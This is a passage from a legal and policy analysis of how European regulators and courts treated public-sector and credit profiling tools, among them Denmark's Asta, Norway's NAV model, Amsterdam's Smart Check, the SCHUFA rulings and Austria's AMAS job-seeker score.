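### Asta and the missing Danish law

The Danish regulator gave a clearer answer about Asta, a tool from the company Schultz for profiling job seekers. Several municipal job centres used it to estimate whether someone newly claiming unemployment benefit would need prolonged contact with the centre. It labelled each person's risk low, medium or high, and caseworkers could sort people by risk when planning how long and how often to meet them.

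The employment ministry's agency asked the regulator about Asta on 4 May 2022, after a question from a political party, and received a reply two weeks later. Datatilsynet's *Udtalelse vedrørende kommuners hjemmel* (2022) explains that Asta used up to 50 pieces of information from the job centre's case system. These included education, languages, the number of driving licences, how often applications had led to interviews, missed meetings, age, sex and the need for an interpreter. The tool compared each person with types of earlier claimants whose contact had been short or long.

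Datatilsynet took the view that municipalities could not rely on consent, because the job centre controls the claimant's income. Even if claimants could refuse without losing anything, they might agree just to avoid seeming difficult. The remaining legal basis was a task in the public interest under Article 6(1)(e). The national law behind such a task can be fairly general when the processing is harmless, but Datatilsynet considered this profiling intrusive and concluded that municipalities needed a clear national provision before they could use Asta. Any health data would also have to meet the stricter conditions of Article 9(2)(g).

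The opinion was not an order, but the government acted on it. In Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Afgørelse fra Ligebehandlingsnævnet og udtalelse fra Datatilsynet om profilafklaringsværktøjet* (2022), the employment minister told parliament in June that municipalities had no direct legal basis for their own profiling tools. The agency asked municipalities and their suppliers to comply. A parliamentary question from a year later, published by Folketinget, describes Asta as closed.

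Denmark also had a national profiling tool, and this one did have its own legislation. According to Datatilsynet's *Fornyet udtalelse til STAR*, it combined job seekers' answers with register data such as age, origin and previous unemployment. STAR had already closed the tool's statistical part by the time of the Asta opinion. According to the minister's letter, it did so because of data protection principles, because some people turned out not to experience the tool as voluntary, and because caseworkers mostly used a different part of it. Denmark's equal treatment board found that using people's origin in the tool did not break the anti-discrimination act.

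Parliament and the ministry eventually supplied the legal basis that Asta had lacked. It has allowed Danish municipalities to use AI in employment services since 1 February 2026, according to *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen* from KL, their national association. The rules cover profiling, suggesting actions, summarising case files and training models. They do not allow decisions based solely on automated processing, and municipalities must tell people that they use AI.

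KL welcomes the freedom this gives each municipality to choose its own tools, but that freedom may be a weakness. The regulator had called for the law to be clearer the more intrusive the processing is. The permission does not distinguish between summarising meeting notes and predicting long-term unemployment, so people can learn little from it about what their job centre may estimate about them.

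### Norway's sickness-absence model

The Norwegian welfare agency, NAV, consulted the regulator before using its model. Norway is not an EU member but applies the GDPR through the European Economic Area. Norwegian law requires a meeting between NAV, the employee and the employer by the 26th week of sick leave, unless the meeting is obviously unnecessary. NAV has to decide in week 17 whether to hold one. It believed it was holding too many of these meetings and trained a model to predict how much longer each absence would last.

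An adviser would see the prediction along with three factors that pointed to a longer absence and three that pointed to a shorter one. The adviser would also see whether the employee and employer wanted a meeting, and would then decide.

NAV brought an almost finished tool to the sandbox in spring 2021. The project's final report, NAV (2022), treats training and use separately. To use the tool, NAV could probably rely on its duty to decide whether a meeting is needed, together with its general powers to collect information for its cases. The adviser already has to estimate how long the absence will last, and the model would help with that estimate.

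The same provisions were a doubtful basis for training the model. They concern the person whose meeting NAV is considering, whereas the training data came from many more people, who were no longer on sick leave and gained nothing from the processing. Their records included diagnoses and doctors' free-text comments, and they could not have learned from the legislation that NAV might later use these to build a model. The NAV report concludes that NAV would need clear legislation to develop the model further.

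*NAV*, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority's short English version of its report, states that NAV has a legal basis for using AI as support. The full report adds the condition that NAV must also have a legal basis for developing the model. On that view, an agency that trains a model unlawfully cannot make using it lawful by citing a different statute.

The EDPB was more flexible in its 2024 opinion on AI models. It accepted that if a controller trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not by itself make later use unlawful. A model that is just a few weights in a formula might count as anonymous. The Norwegian approach protects former clients better, because under the EDPB's approach an agency could ignore the law during training and lose little.

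Asta's legal problem was with its use, whereas NAV's was with training. Schultz said that it had trained Asta on anonymised records, and the Danish regulator did not examine this claim, so its opinion was about use. If the records really were anonymous, the GDPR did not restrict training on them. To avoid its problem, NAV would have needed records anonymised to the same standard, and diagnoses and free text are difficult to anonymise.

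The project also considered Article 22 because NAV hoped to automate the whole decision one day. Calling someone to a meeting could be significant enough to fall under the article, because an employee who fails to attend may eventually lose sickness benefit. A decision not to hold a meeting might fall outside it, provided the employee has a real opportunity to ask for one. The NAV report cautions that some people on long-term sick leave will not have the energy to ask. It also warns that even when an adviser is in charge, a heavy workload could lead the adviser to accept every prediction automatically.

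The sandbox's conclusions were advisory, and the regulator neither approved nor banned the model. This arrangement encourages agencies to be frank about legal doubts. It also meant that NAV received no penalty for training the model on data it may have had no right to use for that purpose.

### Italy's fines in Friuli Venezia Giulia and Trento

Italy's regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, was stricter. In December 2022 it fined three public health authorities in the region of Friuli Venezia Giulia €55,000 each. They had used an algorithm on patients' health records to identify those likely to suffer complications from COVID-19, so that doctors could contact them early. A doctor had reported the scheme to the Garante.

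The Garante found that the health authorities had no adequate legal basis, even though their purpose was benevolent and they already held the records. It held that searching everyone's files to predict who may need treatment is different from treating a patient, and requires specific legislation with safeguards. The authorities had also failed to inform patients properly or carry out an impact assessment. The Garante ordered them to erase the data they had produced.

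Of the regulators' cases, this one is closest to the scores in the earlier examples, because it involved existing public records, a prediction about each person and an intended action. The Garante treated the scoring as profiling that needed its own law, even though the aim was to help people, which was also Gladsaxe's aim.

The Garante's January 2024 decision against the city of Trento is better known but less relevant to administrative data. Trento took part in two EU-funded research projects, Marvel and Protector. Marvel's partners analysed street surveillance video and microphone audio to detect dangerous events. Protector's partners analysed surveillance video and hostile social media comments to identify threats to places of worship. Neither project scored residents from tax, benefit or health files.

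Trento argued that it was doing scientific research and had anonymised the material. The Garante rejected both defences. Research was not among the city's official tasks, and the city could not cite another law that justified processing such data, some of which concerned crimes and religious beliefs. The anonymisation was too weak, and the city had shared data with its project partners. It had also given the public incomplete information and had not assessed the impact beforehand. The Garante fined the city €50,000 and ordered it to erase the data.

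EU funding evidently did not provide a legal basis. The decision suggests that a municipality cannot make research one of its own tasks by joining a university's project. A university would not necessarily have failed in the same way, because research is already one of its tasks.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam worked harder on fairness than most of these organisations but still stopped its project. The city wanted a model to select social assistance applications for closer investigation, replacing part of the selection by caseworkers. An investigation could uncover a mistake or fraud, but it could also subject someone with a valid claim to intrusive questions while they waited for money. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in a joint investigation published in June 2025.

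Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefit applications and the applicant's assets. The developers left out nationality and sex, and avoided postcodes because they can act as a substitute for ethnic origin. They trained the model on the city's past investigations, so it could still learn from officials' choices about whom to investigate.

The main bias test compared how often the model wrongly flagged applicants from different groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 Dutch and 100 foreign applicants all filled in their forms correctly. If the model flags 10 of the Dutch applicants and 20 of the foreign ones, foreign applicants face twice the risk of a pointless investigation. The city could calculate this only by linking the scores to people's nationality, which the model did not use. The NAV report describes the same difficulty, that an agency may have to process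 more personal data to find out whether it is treating people fairly.

In the tests on old files, the first version wrongly flagged foreign nationals and people with a non-Western background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training cases, which reduced the differences. The city then ran a pilot with new applications in 2023, in which the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

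The city ended Smart Check that November, though no regulator had ordered it to. A council that represents benefit recipients had opposed the project from the start, partly because it thought the city should not treat applicants as suspects. After the poor results, the city had little answer to the council's objections.

### What the words "research" and "pilot" were worth

The projects differed in how far they got and in why they stopped or changed:

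| Project | Furthest stage | Main legal weakness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladsaxe | Development | No law for linking the files | The municipality stopped it |
| Decision Support | Pilot on 208 cases | Doubts about testing on real cases | Further pilots on hold |
| Asta | In use at job centres | No clear law for the profiling | Closed after an opinion, new law in 2026 |
| NAV | Almost ready for use | No clear law for the training | Advice to seek legislation |
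| Friuli Venezia Giulia | Scores computed for patients | No law for the profiling | Three fines of €55,000 and erasure |
| Trento | Research on live data | No research task, weak anonymisation | Fine of €50,000 and erasure |
| Smart Check | Pilot on new applications | No finding by a regulator | The city stopped it |

Calling a project a pilot or research did not make unlawful processing lawful in any of the regulators' decisions or opinions. Trento relied on the label most directly and lost. The research rules centred on Article 89 might have helped a body with a real research task and strong safeguards, but they would not have covered a municipality that scored a child to decide how to respond. A legal memo published by Københavns Kommune, the city of Copenhagen, set out to examine whether there was a legal basis for training a planned decision-support model, not only for using it on residents.

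Calling a project a pilot or research may still have helped its organisers. The child-protection researchers tested their tool on 208 cases without telling the families, and NAV trained a nearly complete model before asking whether it was allowed to. Neither seems to have been penalised for this. A small trial does less damage than a national system, and under *TR v Land Hessen* a regulator may take that into account. But both sets of fines in the table came from Italy, so the difference may reflect national enforcement habits more than regulators' views of pilots.

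A pilot can also protect the people in it, if the office decides in advance what would make it stop and then checks for those conditions. Amsterdam compared the model with its caseworkers, measured who was harmed by the model's mistakes, and abandoned it when the results were bad. Tests on old files alone would have misled the city, because the corrected model had looked fair in those tests.

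## Court rulings that a score can itself be a decision, 2023 to 2026

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if somebody else then acts on it. The case, C-634/21, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. The ruling weakened a defence available to most of these projects, whose scores had seemed to fall outside Article 22 because an official was supposed to make the final decision.

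### The refused loan behind the SCHUFA case

SCHUFA sells lenders and other firms estimates of how likely people are to pay. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group has in the past. An employment office that scores job seekers uses much the same method.

According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the case began in July 2018, when a woman applied to the lender TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as a "significantly increased to high risk". The bank turned her down, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments.

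She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and wanted it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The regulator in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA in June 2020, and she went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 that court asked the Court of Justice whether the score was itself a decision.

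### How the Court reached its answer

Article 22(1) applies only if three conditions are met. *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* reprints the judgment, with a commentary by Noguera. The judgment contains the Court's reasoning on each condition.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but under Recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". The Court read it broadly enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
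2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's activity was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described the score as automated.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score was too low, the bank refused the loan in almost all cases.

The Court assessed automation by looking at SCHUFA's calculation, and the effect by looking at the bank's refusal. This allowed Article 22 to cover a process that involved a human. Noguera writes that a bank employee made the final decision, and that companies had generally believed such a step was enough to avoid Article 22.

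The ruling treats an agency's score as an automated individual decision only if the score has decisive influence, meaning that a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

The Court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation of its logic, because it would have made no automated decision. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Companies could also escape Article 22 by splitting one process between two firms.

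### A prohibition, and limits on the laws that lift it

Once a score counts as a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless it is needed for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The Court confirmed that the prohibition applies even if no one invokes it, as the Article 29 Working Party had argued.

Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act might have served as an authorising law. The Wiesbaden court doubted that it qualified, partly because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court but gave it criteria for deciding.

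A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Following Recital 71, the Court said these include sound statistical procedures, steps to reduce errors and the prevention of discrimination. They also include the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision, so national safeguards must at least match the minimum list in Article 22(3), as Geburczyk had argued.

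The law must also respect the GDPR's general principles in Article 5 and fit one of the legal bases in Article 6. For private companies, the Court held that a state may not add its own conditions to consent, contract or legitimate interests, or fix in advance how to balance a company's interests against a person's. But Article 6(3) lets states write more detailed rules for legal obligations and public tasks, so parliaments have more room to authorise a welfare office's score than a credit agency's.

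German legislators have been working on a replacement, § 37a, which would expressly permit calculating scores, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*.

### Does the test confuse preparation with decision?

Credit agencies object that they only supply information. In their view, which resembles Helbing's, a score prepares a decision that someone else is free to make differently. In a later case, the Austrian agency KSV1870 argued that it had no say in whether a supplier accepted a customer and no influence on the supplier's criteria.

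Under the SCHUFA test, the legality of calculating a score depends on what another company does with it. A credit agency could send the same score to a bank that weighs it against income and savings and to a shop that rejects everyone below a fixed number. Only the score sent to the shop would clearly be a decision, although the agency did the same work for both.

But the agency can ask its clients how they use the score, and it can set conditions in its contracts. In the original case, SCHUFA had gone further and supplied a scorecard designed specially for TeamBank's loans, so it had good reason to expect TeamBank to rely on it.

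The gap in protection is a good reason for the Court's reading but not a conclusive one. Legislators could have closed the gap by requiring the bank to obtain an explanation from the agency and pass it on. That would have kept responsibility with the bank, which refused the loan, but it would have left the applicant relying on the bank to press the agency for details, which it had little reason to do.

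The vagueness of "strongly" is harder to defend. The judgment also says the score plays "a determining role", and cites refusal in "almost all cases" as evidence, but it gives no threshold. A high refusal rate is not enough to show how much the score mattered, because a court also has to know what would have happened without it. Suppose a bank refuses 95 out of 100 applicants with low scores, but would have refused 90 of them anyway because their incomes were too low. The score then changed only five outcomes. If all the applicants had adequate incomes, it may have changed all 95.

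A vague test is harder to evade than a numerical threshold. If the Court had said that a score is decisive when it accounts for more than half of a decision, firms could have given it a formal weight of 49% and continued as before. But the vagueness also creates uncertainty, and national courts have disagreed about who must prove the score's influence and how.

### The right to an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated credit assessment, had found that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked about the assessment, the agency gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

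She won an order for a proper explanation, and an Austrian court upheld it in substance in 2019. The agency told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the order, thought the agency had done enough. A second court then appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert's list included the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency was telling the truth.

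The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people in her position a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of its result. This went further than the Working Party's reading. According to the Court, people need to understand the reasons for a decision to use their right to contest it.

The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The controller must give an explanation even if the mathematics is difficult. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result.

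The case of the 54-year-old job seeker whose vocational certificate never reached the register shows why this is useful. The formula and the weights would give her everything she needed to check her score of 62%, but she probably wouldn't understand them. If the office told her that a recorded qualification would have lowered the score to 48%, she would see at once that something was missing from her file.

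Such an explanation is less reliable for a model with hundreds of inputs, because many changes could move a person below the cut-off and the controller chooses which to mention. An office could truthfully tell someone that being ten years younger would have helped, but leave out an error she could correct. The right to a copy of her own data, which the Court treated separately, is therefore still important.

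The agency also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a controller who thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a state may not decide the outcome of such conflicts in advance.

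Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's supervisory authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular about it to the trade body for credit agencies. In May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling to another agency, which had claimed trade secrecy without identifying the secrets or submitting them for review. PPC Land reports that the agency had denied making any automated decisions, and that the complainant's scores came to light only during the court case.

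### One refusal, two different answers

The most instructive application so far is a decision of 25 September 2025 by the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) about an electricity and gas supplier. In October 2023, an agent applied for a contract on a man's behalf. Within a minute, the supplier sent one email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. It had automatically fetched his score from KSV1870, where a higher score means greater risk. He said his score was 403, and the supplier's letters suggested that it refused everyone at 400 or above.

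The Datenschutzbehörde found that both companies had made an automated decision. No employee could have checked the application, queried the database and written the refusal in one minute. The effect was significant because the man had to find another supplier and ended up with a more expensive contract for a basic need.

The supplier's decision was nevertheless lawful, because it was necessary for entering into a contract. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month. Checking them by hand, at half an hour each, would have taken 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees, which the regulator thought was too much to require. The supplier had also let the man put his case afterwards and had offered him a different tariff.

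KSV1870 could not use the same exception, since it had no contract with him and never intended to have one. He had not consented, and no law authorised the score. The regulator banned the agency from calculating scores about him for use in automated decisions unless he agreed. The supplier could therefore refuse people automatically based on a score that the agency was not allowed to produce. This follows from the wording of Article 22(2)(a), but it makes little practical sense. The decision was open to appeal when the regulator issued it.

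The regulator also found both companies' explanations inadequate. KSV1870 had told the man that each factor could have a positive, negative or neutral effect on his score. The Datenschutzbehörde called this trivial, since no other effect is conceivable. It ordered KSV1870 to explain which data it had used, how much each item mattered and what the score could mean for a contract, in terms an average person would understand.

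The woman in the original SCHUFA case also won, seven years after her loan application. PPC Land reports that the Wiesbaden court ruled on 19 November 2025 that SCHUFA must list the factors behind her score in order of influence and explain why they help predict repayment. SCHUFA may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The court found that TeamBank's reliance on a specially designed score was enough for the score to count as a decision, although TeamBank had insisted that it was only one consideration among several. The court gave permission to appeal.

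### Must a person prove that the score decided the case?

The Wiesbaden claimant could point to a particular loan, but many others have challenged scoring in general, and German courts have disagreed about their claims. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth, a regional court, presumed that a company that pays for a score relies strongly on it, unless the agency shows otherwise. PayTechLaw reports that the court awarded the claimant €3,000 for several breaches. It also reports that a court in Leipzig thought even an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough.

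Higher courts have been less favorable to claimants. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) holds that a score is not an automated decision merely because it might influence one. The Higher Regional Court in Munich (OLG München) took the same view twice in July 2025. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), it refused to ban scoring where the claimant had not shown a decision based mainly on the score.

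In the other Munich order, OLG München (2025), dated 21 July, the court required the claimant to prove that someone had denied him a specific contract mainly because of a negative report. His general references to credit card applications and car finance were not enough. He also produced one refusal from a bank, but the bank had refused him because no score was available. The agency had stopped scoring him automatically, at his own request, until the lawsuit was over.

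The Munich judges saw no decision under Article 22, and so no duty to explain the logic behind the score. They added that even if there were such a duty, the agency's general description of its comparison groups would have been enough, which is hard to reconcile with what the Wiesbaden court demanded four months later. The order gave only a preliminary view, and the man withdrew his appeal in September.

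Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, ruled similarly on 11 June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A low score could have led it to refuse him payment by invoice or instalments, and a lower court held that this possibility entitled him to an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that judgment because the lower court had not established that anyone had made such a decision about him. It relied on its earlier rulings, including one of 17 December 2025.

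In another credit-scoring case decided the same day, the court held that a score is personal data but that the general economic statistics used to calculate it are not, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. The court left open whether an agency might still have to disclose those statistics when explaining an automated decision.

The stricter courts have the better reading of the SCHUFA judgment. The Court of Justice answered a question about a real refusal and made its answer conditional on strong reliance on the score. That condition would be pointless if every score were a decision. The stricter reading does make it hard for claimants to get an explanation, because they must first show that the score was decisive, and they may need the explanation to find that out. A claimant can ask the agency who received the score and then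 ask that company why it refused, but the company may answer vaguely.

A presumption like the one in Bayreuth would ease this problem because the company and the agency, unlike the customer, know how they use the score. But a company's paying for a score shows only that the score is useful. A fairer rule might require the person to identify a specific refusal and then require the companies to show what else they considered.

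The Court of Justice may get a chance to settle this. In December 2025, Kellner and Legath reported a new request for a ruling on automated credit scoring under Article 22 (*Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*). The Court appears not to have ruled on it by early December 2026.

### What carries over to public bodies

In the SCHUFA ruling, the Court based its broad reading of "decision" on the wording and purpose of Article 22, which apply equally to governments. A narrow reading of the ruling would limit it to credit agencies, their clients and contracts. Noguera expects it to affect health, insurance, housing and employment.

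The ruling is easiest to apply to government when one public body computes a score and another acts on it. If a national agency sent municipalities a fraud score for each benefit claimant, the municipalities, like TeamBank, could be unable to explain it. If they almost always followed the score, the agency could not avoid Article 22 by insisting that the municipalities made the decisions.

Often, though, a single authority both calculates the score and uses it. An employment office that builds its own model has the formula, the data and the client's file, so it can explain the score, and that part of the Court's argument about a gap in protection does not apply. The rest still does, because the office could call the score mere preparation and deny that it owed anyone an explanation. It would also be odd if a job seeker had more protection when the office bought its scores from a contractor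 than when it calculated them itself. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) applied the SCHUFA test to AMAS, the Austrian job-seeker score, two weeks after the Court's ruling.

Even when a single authority is involved, decisive influence depends on what actually determines the outcomes. This differs from the older test of meaningful human involvement, which is whether the caseworker has the power, information and time to change the outcome.

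The two tests can lead to different results. Suppose caseworkers have half an hour for each file and full authority to disagree with the model, and still refuse a course to 380 of the 400 people it flags. These may well be human decisions under the older test, but the score may be the decision under the SCHUFA test, because the Court did not ask how carefully the bank had considered each application. The office's best defence would be to show that its caseworkers would have refused most of those people without the score.

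An office can collect evidence of a score's influence by having caseworkers record their own assessment before they see the score. The Danish child-protection pilot recorded something close to this, and social workers changed their own scores in 21% of cases. The tool evidently did not determine most assessments, but it may still have been decisive for the 16-year-old whose score went from 4 to 8. If courts look at the individual case, as those in Munich and Vienna do, that child could have a claim.

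The effect must also be significant. If a job centre relied entirely on a score to decide whether an interview lasts 20 minutes or 40, the effect would probably not be significant enough, but it would be if the score determined who could have a training place.

Public bodies have fewer ways than companies to justify a score that counts as a decision. The Austrian energy supplier could rely on a contract and on the cost of 18 extra employees. A benefits office with the same workload can rarely use the exceptions for contracts and consent, so it needs an authorising law with the safeguards the Court listed. Saving staff time may be a good reason for parliament to pass such a law, but it does not justify the score without one.

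Governments usually hide their models to stop people from gaming them, as the Dutch government did with SyRI, and that does not make the models trade secrets. A contractor's model may be one, in which case the government office using it would have to submit the disputed details to a regulator or a court. To keep a model secret to prevent fraud, a state would need a necessary and proportionate law under Article 23. The Court's objection to Austria's blanket rule on trade secrets suggests that a court should be suspicious of any law that leaves people with no explanation at all, but it does not directly decide whether a law such as Germany's, which keeps tax risk scores secret, goes too far.

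## The Austrian job-seeker score before the regulator and the courts, 2016 to 2025

Austria's employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), let outsiders see how its score worked, whereas the Dutch government kept SyRI's risk model secret. The Viennese research company Synthesis Forschung built the model behind the scoring system, AMAS, for AMS. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) explained the cut-offs and printed one full set of weights, so anyone could calculate how the formula affected the score of a mother or a man of 55. The legal dispute over AMAS lasted from 2020 to 2025 and produced four rulings. They dealt mainly with what the legislation allowed and how much AMS's advisers really decided, and only a little with the weights.

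### Three groups of job seekers

AMS began developing AMAS in 2016, when unemployment was unusually high. An AMS presentation by Marte-Huainigg (2020), in *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, shows the rate rising from 5.9% in 2008 to 9.1% in 2015 and 2016. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* links the project to austerity and to a style of management that tries to save money while treating the unemployed as customers. AMS's own reason, given in a note on how to explain the system to clients, was that it expected its subsidies to achieve more if it took people's job-market chances into account.

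The model estimates the probability that a person will work for a certain number of days, not counting subsidised jobs. Holl and colleagues used two definitions of success. The short-term one is at least 90 days of work within seven months, and the long-term one is at least 180 days within two years. AMS combined them to form three groups:

| Chances | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Short-term chance above 66% | Mainly quick placement in a job |
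| Medium | Everyone else | The full range of services, and the most funding |
| Low | Long-term chance below 25% | Most measures, but no expensive specialist training |

PPC Land reports that people in the low group could still use 90–95% of the support measures. AMS planned to have outside organisations counsel them more intensively, which would leave its own staff more time for the medium group and for finding vacancies.

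The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, later listed in its judgment the ten kinds of information AMAS used: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, earlier career, the regional labour market and the length of the current spell with AMS. Most of the categories were coarse. Education had three levels, the highest of which included everyone from school-leavers with the Matura (the Austrian university entrance exam) to university graduates. Occupations were either "production" or "services". AMAS had no information on a person's motivation, debts, housing or addictions.

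The variables for earlier career covered the previous four years. They showed whether the person had worked at least 75% of the time, in how many of those years they had been registered with AMS, whether any spell had lasted 180 days, and what kind of AMS programme they had joined. Because the model needed complete social insurance records for this, Synthesis built separate versions for young people, recent migrants and people with interrupted careers, and described these versions' estimates as only partly valid.

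### One calculation with the published weights

Holl and colleagues printed the equation for the short-term chance at the start of a spell, for people with complete records. It is a logistic regression, like the invented employment-office model described earlier. The starting value is 0.10, which converts to 52%. This is the score of an Austrian man under 30 who has only compulsory schooling, comes from a service job, lives in a district with a good labour market, has worked steadily and has not been registered with AMS in the past four years.

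Now take a man of 35 who has completed an apprenticeship and was registered with AMS in one of those four years. In all other respects he matches the first man, so his sum is:

0.10 − 0.13 (aged 30 to 49) + 0.28 (apprenticeship) + 0.65 (one earlier year with AMS) = 0.90

That gives him a score of 71% and puts him in the high group. A score above 66% requires a sum of more than about 0.66. The next table changes his sex, age, health or care duties and leaves everything else alone:

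| Person | Change to the sum | Sum | Score | Above 66%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 35, with or without care duties | None | 0.90 | 71% | Yes |
| Woman of 35 without care duties | −0.14 | 0.76 | 68% | Yes |
| Woman of 35 with care duties | −0.14 − 0.15 | 0.61 | 65% | No |
| Man of 55 | −0.70 instead of −0.13 | 0.33 | 58% | No |
| Man of 35 with a health impairment | −0.67 | 0.23 | 56% | No |

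The model counts care duties only for women, so a father and a mother with identical careers can be placed in different groups. This is also why the final table of results has 81,000 rows, one for each possible combination of characteristics. The table would have 108,000 rows if the model counted men's care duties too. The weight of −0.15 may accurately summarize how mothers had fared in the labour market, but the formula cannot account for a father who looks after his children alone, or a mother whose own parents do most of the childcare.

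Dropping below 66% does not necessarily harm the mother, because the medium group was supposed to get the most help. Someone could lose access to a course by falling below 25% and into the low group, but that depends on the long-term model, whose weights are not in the 2018 document. A low short-term score alone does not put anyone in the low group. A woman of 55 with an impairment and only compulsory schooling, but otherwise like the man with the starting value, has a short-term chance of about 20%. She would still belong to the medium group if her long-term chance were 25% or more. Age and poor health probably lower that chance too, but the published equation doesn't show by how much.

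Some other weights are surprising. Being registered with AMS in three or four of the past four years adds 1.98, the largest weight in the equation, probably because many of these people return to seasonal work every year. A Matura or a degree adds only 0.01 compared with compulsory schooling, far less than an apprenticeship does. If the 35-year-old man moved to one of the weakest districts, his score would fall from 71% to 52%, although his abilities would be the same.

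### How often the predictions were right

Holl and colleagues compared the model's predictions with what had happened to people. Among about 440,000 spells with complete records, the model initially put 4% in the low range and 32% in the high range. About 85% of the low predictions and 80% of the high ones were correct. About 2,600 of the roughly 17,600 spells in the low range still led to 180 days of work within two years, and about 28,000 of the roughly 140,800 in the high range did not lead to 90 days of work within seven months. The results table gives no accuracy rate for the medium range, which held nearly two-thirds of the cases.

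The low group was small when people first registered but would have grown. Synthesis re-estimated chances every three months for two years and less often after that. The low range included 45% of people still registered after 12 months and 65% of those still registered after 24 months. At the start of a spell, 39% of men and 21% of women were in the high range. Among people in Vienna with interrupted careers, 29% were in the low range at the start and almost nobody was in the high range.

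The score predicts who will find work with a respectable hit rate of 85%, but it does not estimate how much a course would improve someone's chance, which is what matters for allocating training. Someone with a 20% chance of finding work might gain more from a course than someone with a 50% chance. There is also a risk of circularity, as with the Danish child-protection tool. If AMS gave the low group less training and fewer of them then found jobs, the predictions would look more accurate.

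### The regulator's ban of August 2020

AMS started a pilot at the end of 2018 and planned to make AMAS compulsory for its advisers on 1 January 2021. According to PPC Land, Austria's data protection authority opened an inquiry on its own initiative in March 2020, and AMS sent it detailed documentation on 11 August. Five days later the authority banned AMS from using AMAS to process job seekers' data. The ban would take effect on the planned launch date unless a suitable legal basis existed by then.

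The Verwaltungsgerichtshof summarises the regulator's two grounds. The first was that the law was not precise enough. Austria's data protection act requires an authority to have specific statutory authorisation before it interferes with the right to data protection, and the regulator thought the employment service act described only AMS's general goals and tasks. In its view, AMAS was profiling that produced "informational added value", because the score gave AMS information that was not in the separate facts. It concluded that the law had to mention such profiling expressly.

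The second ground was Article 22 of the GDPR. The regulator accepted that AMS's internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but argued that they did not bind AMS and that nobody outside AMS could enforce them. Advisers also had less time for each interview, so they might routinely adopt the computed value. The regulator concluded that in individual cases a decision could rest solely on the profile.

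The first ground was the stronger one at the time. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had struck down the country's job-seeker profiles for a similar reason two years earlier. The second ground depended on a prediction of how advisers would behave, and the regulator had shown only that the prediction could come true.

### The court's first answer, December 2020

The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban on 18 December 2020, two weeks before it was due to start. It found a legal basis in section 25 of the employment service act, which lets AMS process personal data where this is an essential condition for performing its statutory tasks. JUSLINE's *§ 25 AMSG Datenverarbeitung* also lists the permitted types of data, beginning with names, social insurance numbers, dates of birth, sex and nationality.

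The court rejected the argument about added value. It reasoned that anyone who assesses a job seeker's chances has to weigh the facts, with or without a formula. The GDPR's rules on legal bases do not distinguish between the two methods either. This is true of the wording, but it understates the practical difference, because a formula applies the same weights to every client in the country, while a caseworker's impression affects only that caseworker's clients.

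The court held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention, and that AMAS was just one source of information for the adviser. AMS's federal guideline, which was binding on all its offices, required advisers to discuss the score with the job seeker, record any disagreement and then make the decision themselves.
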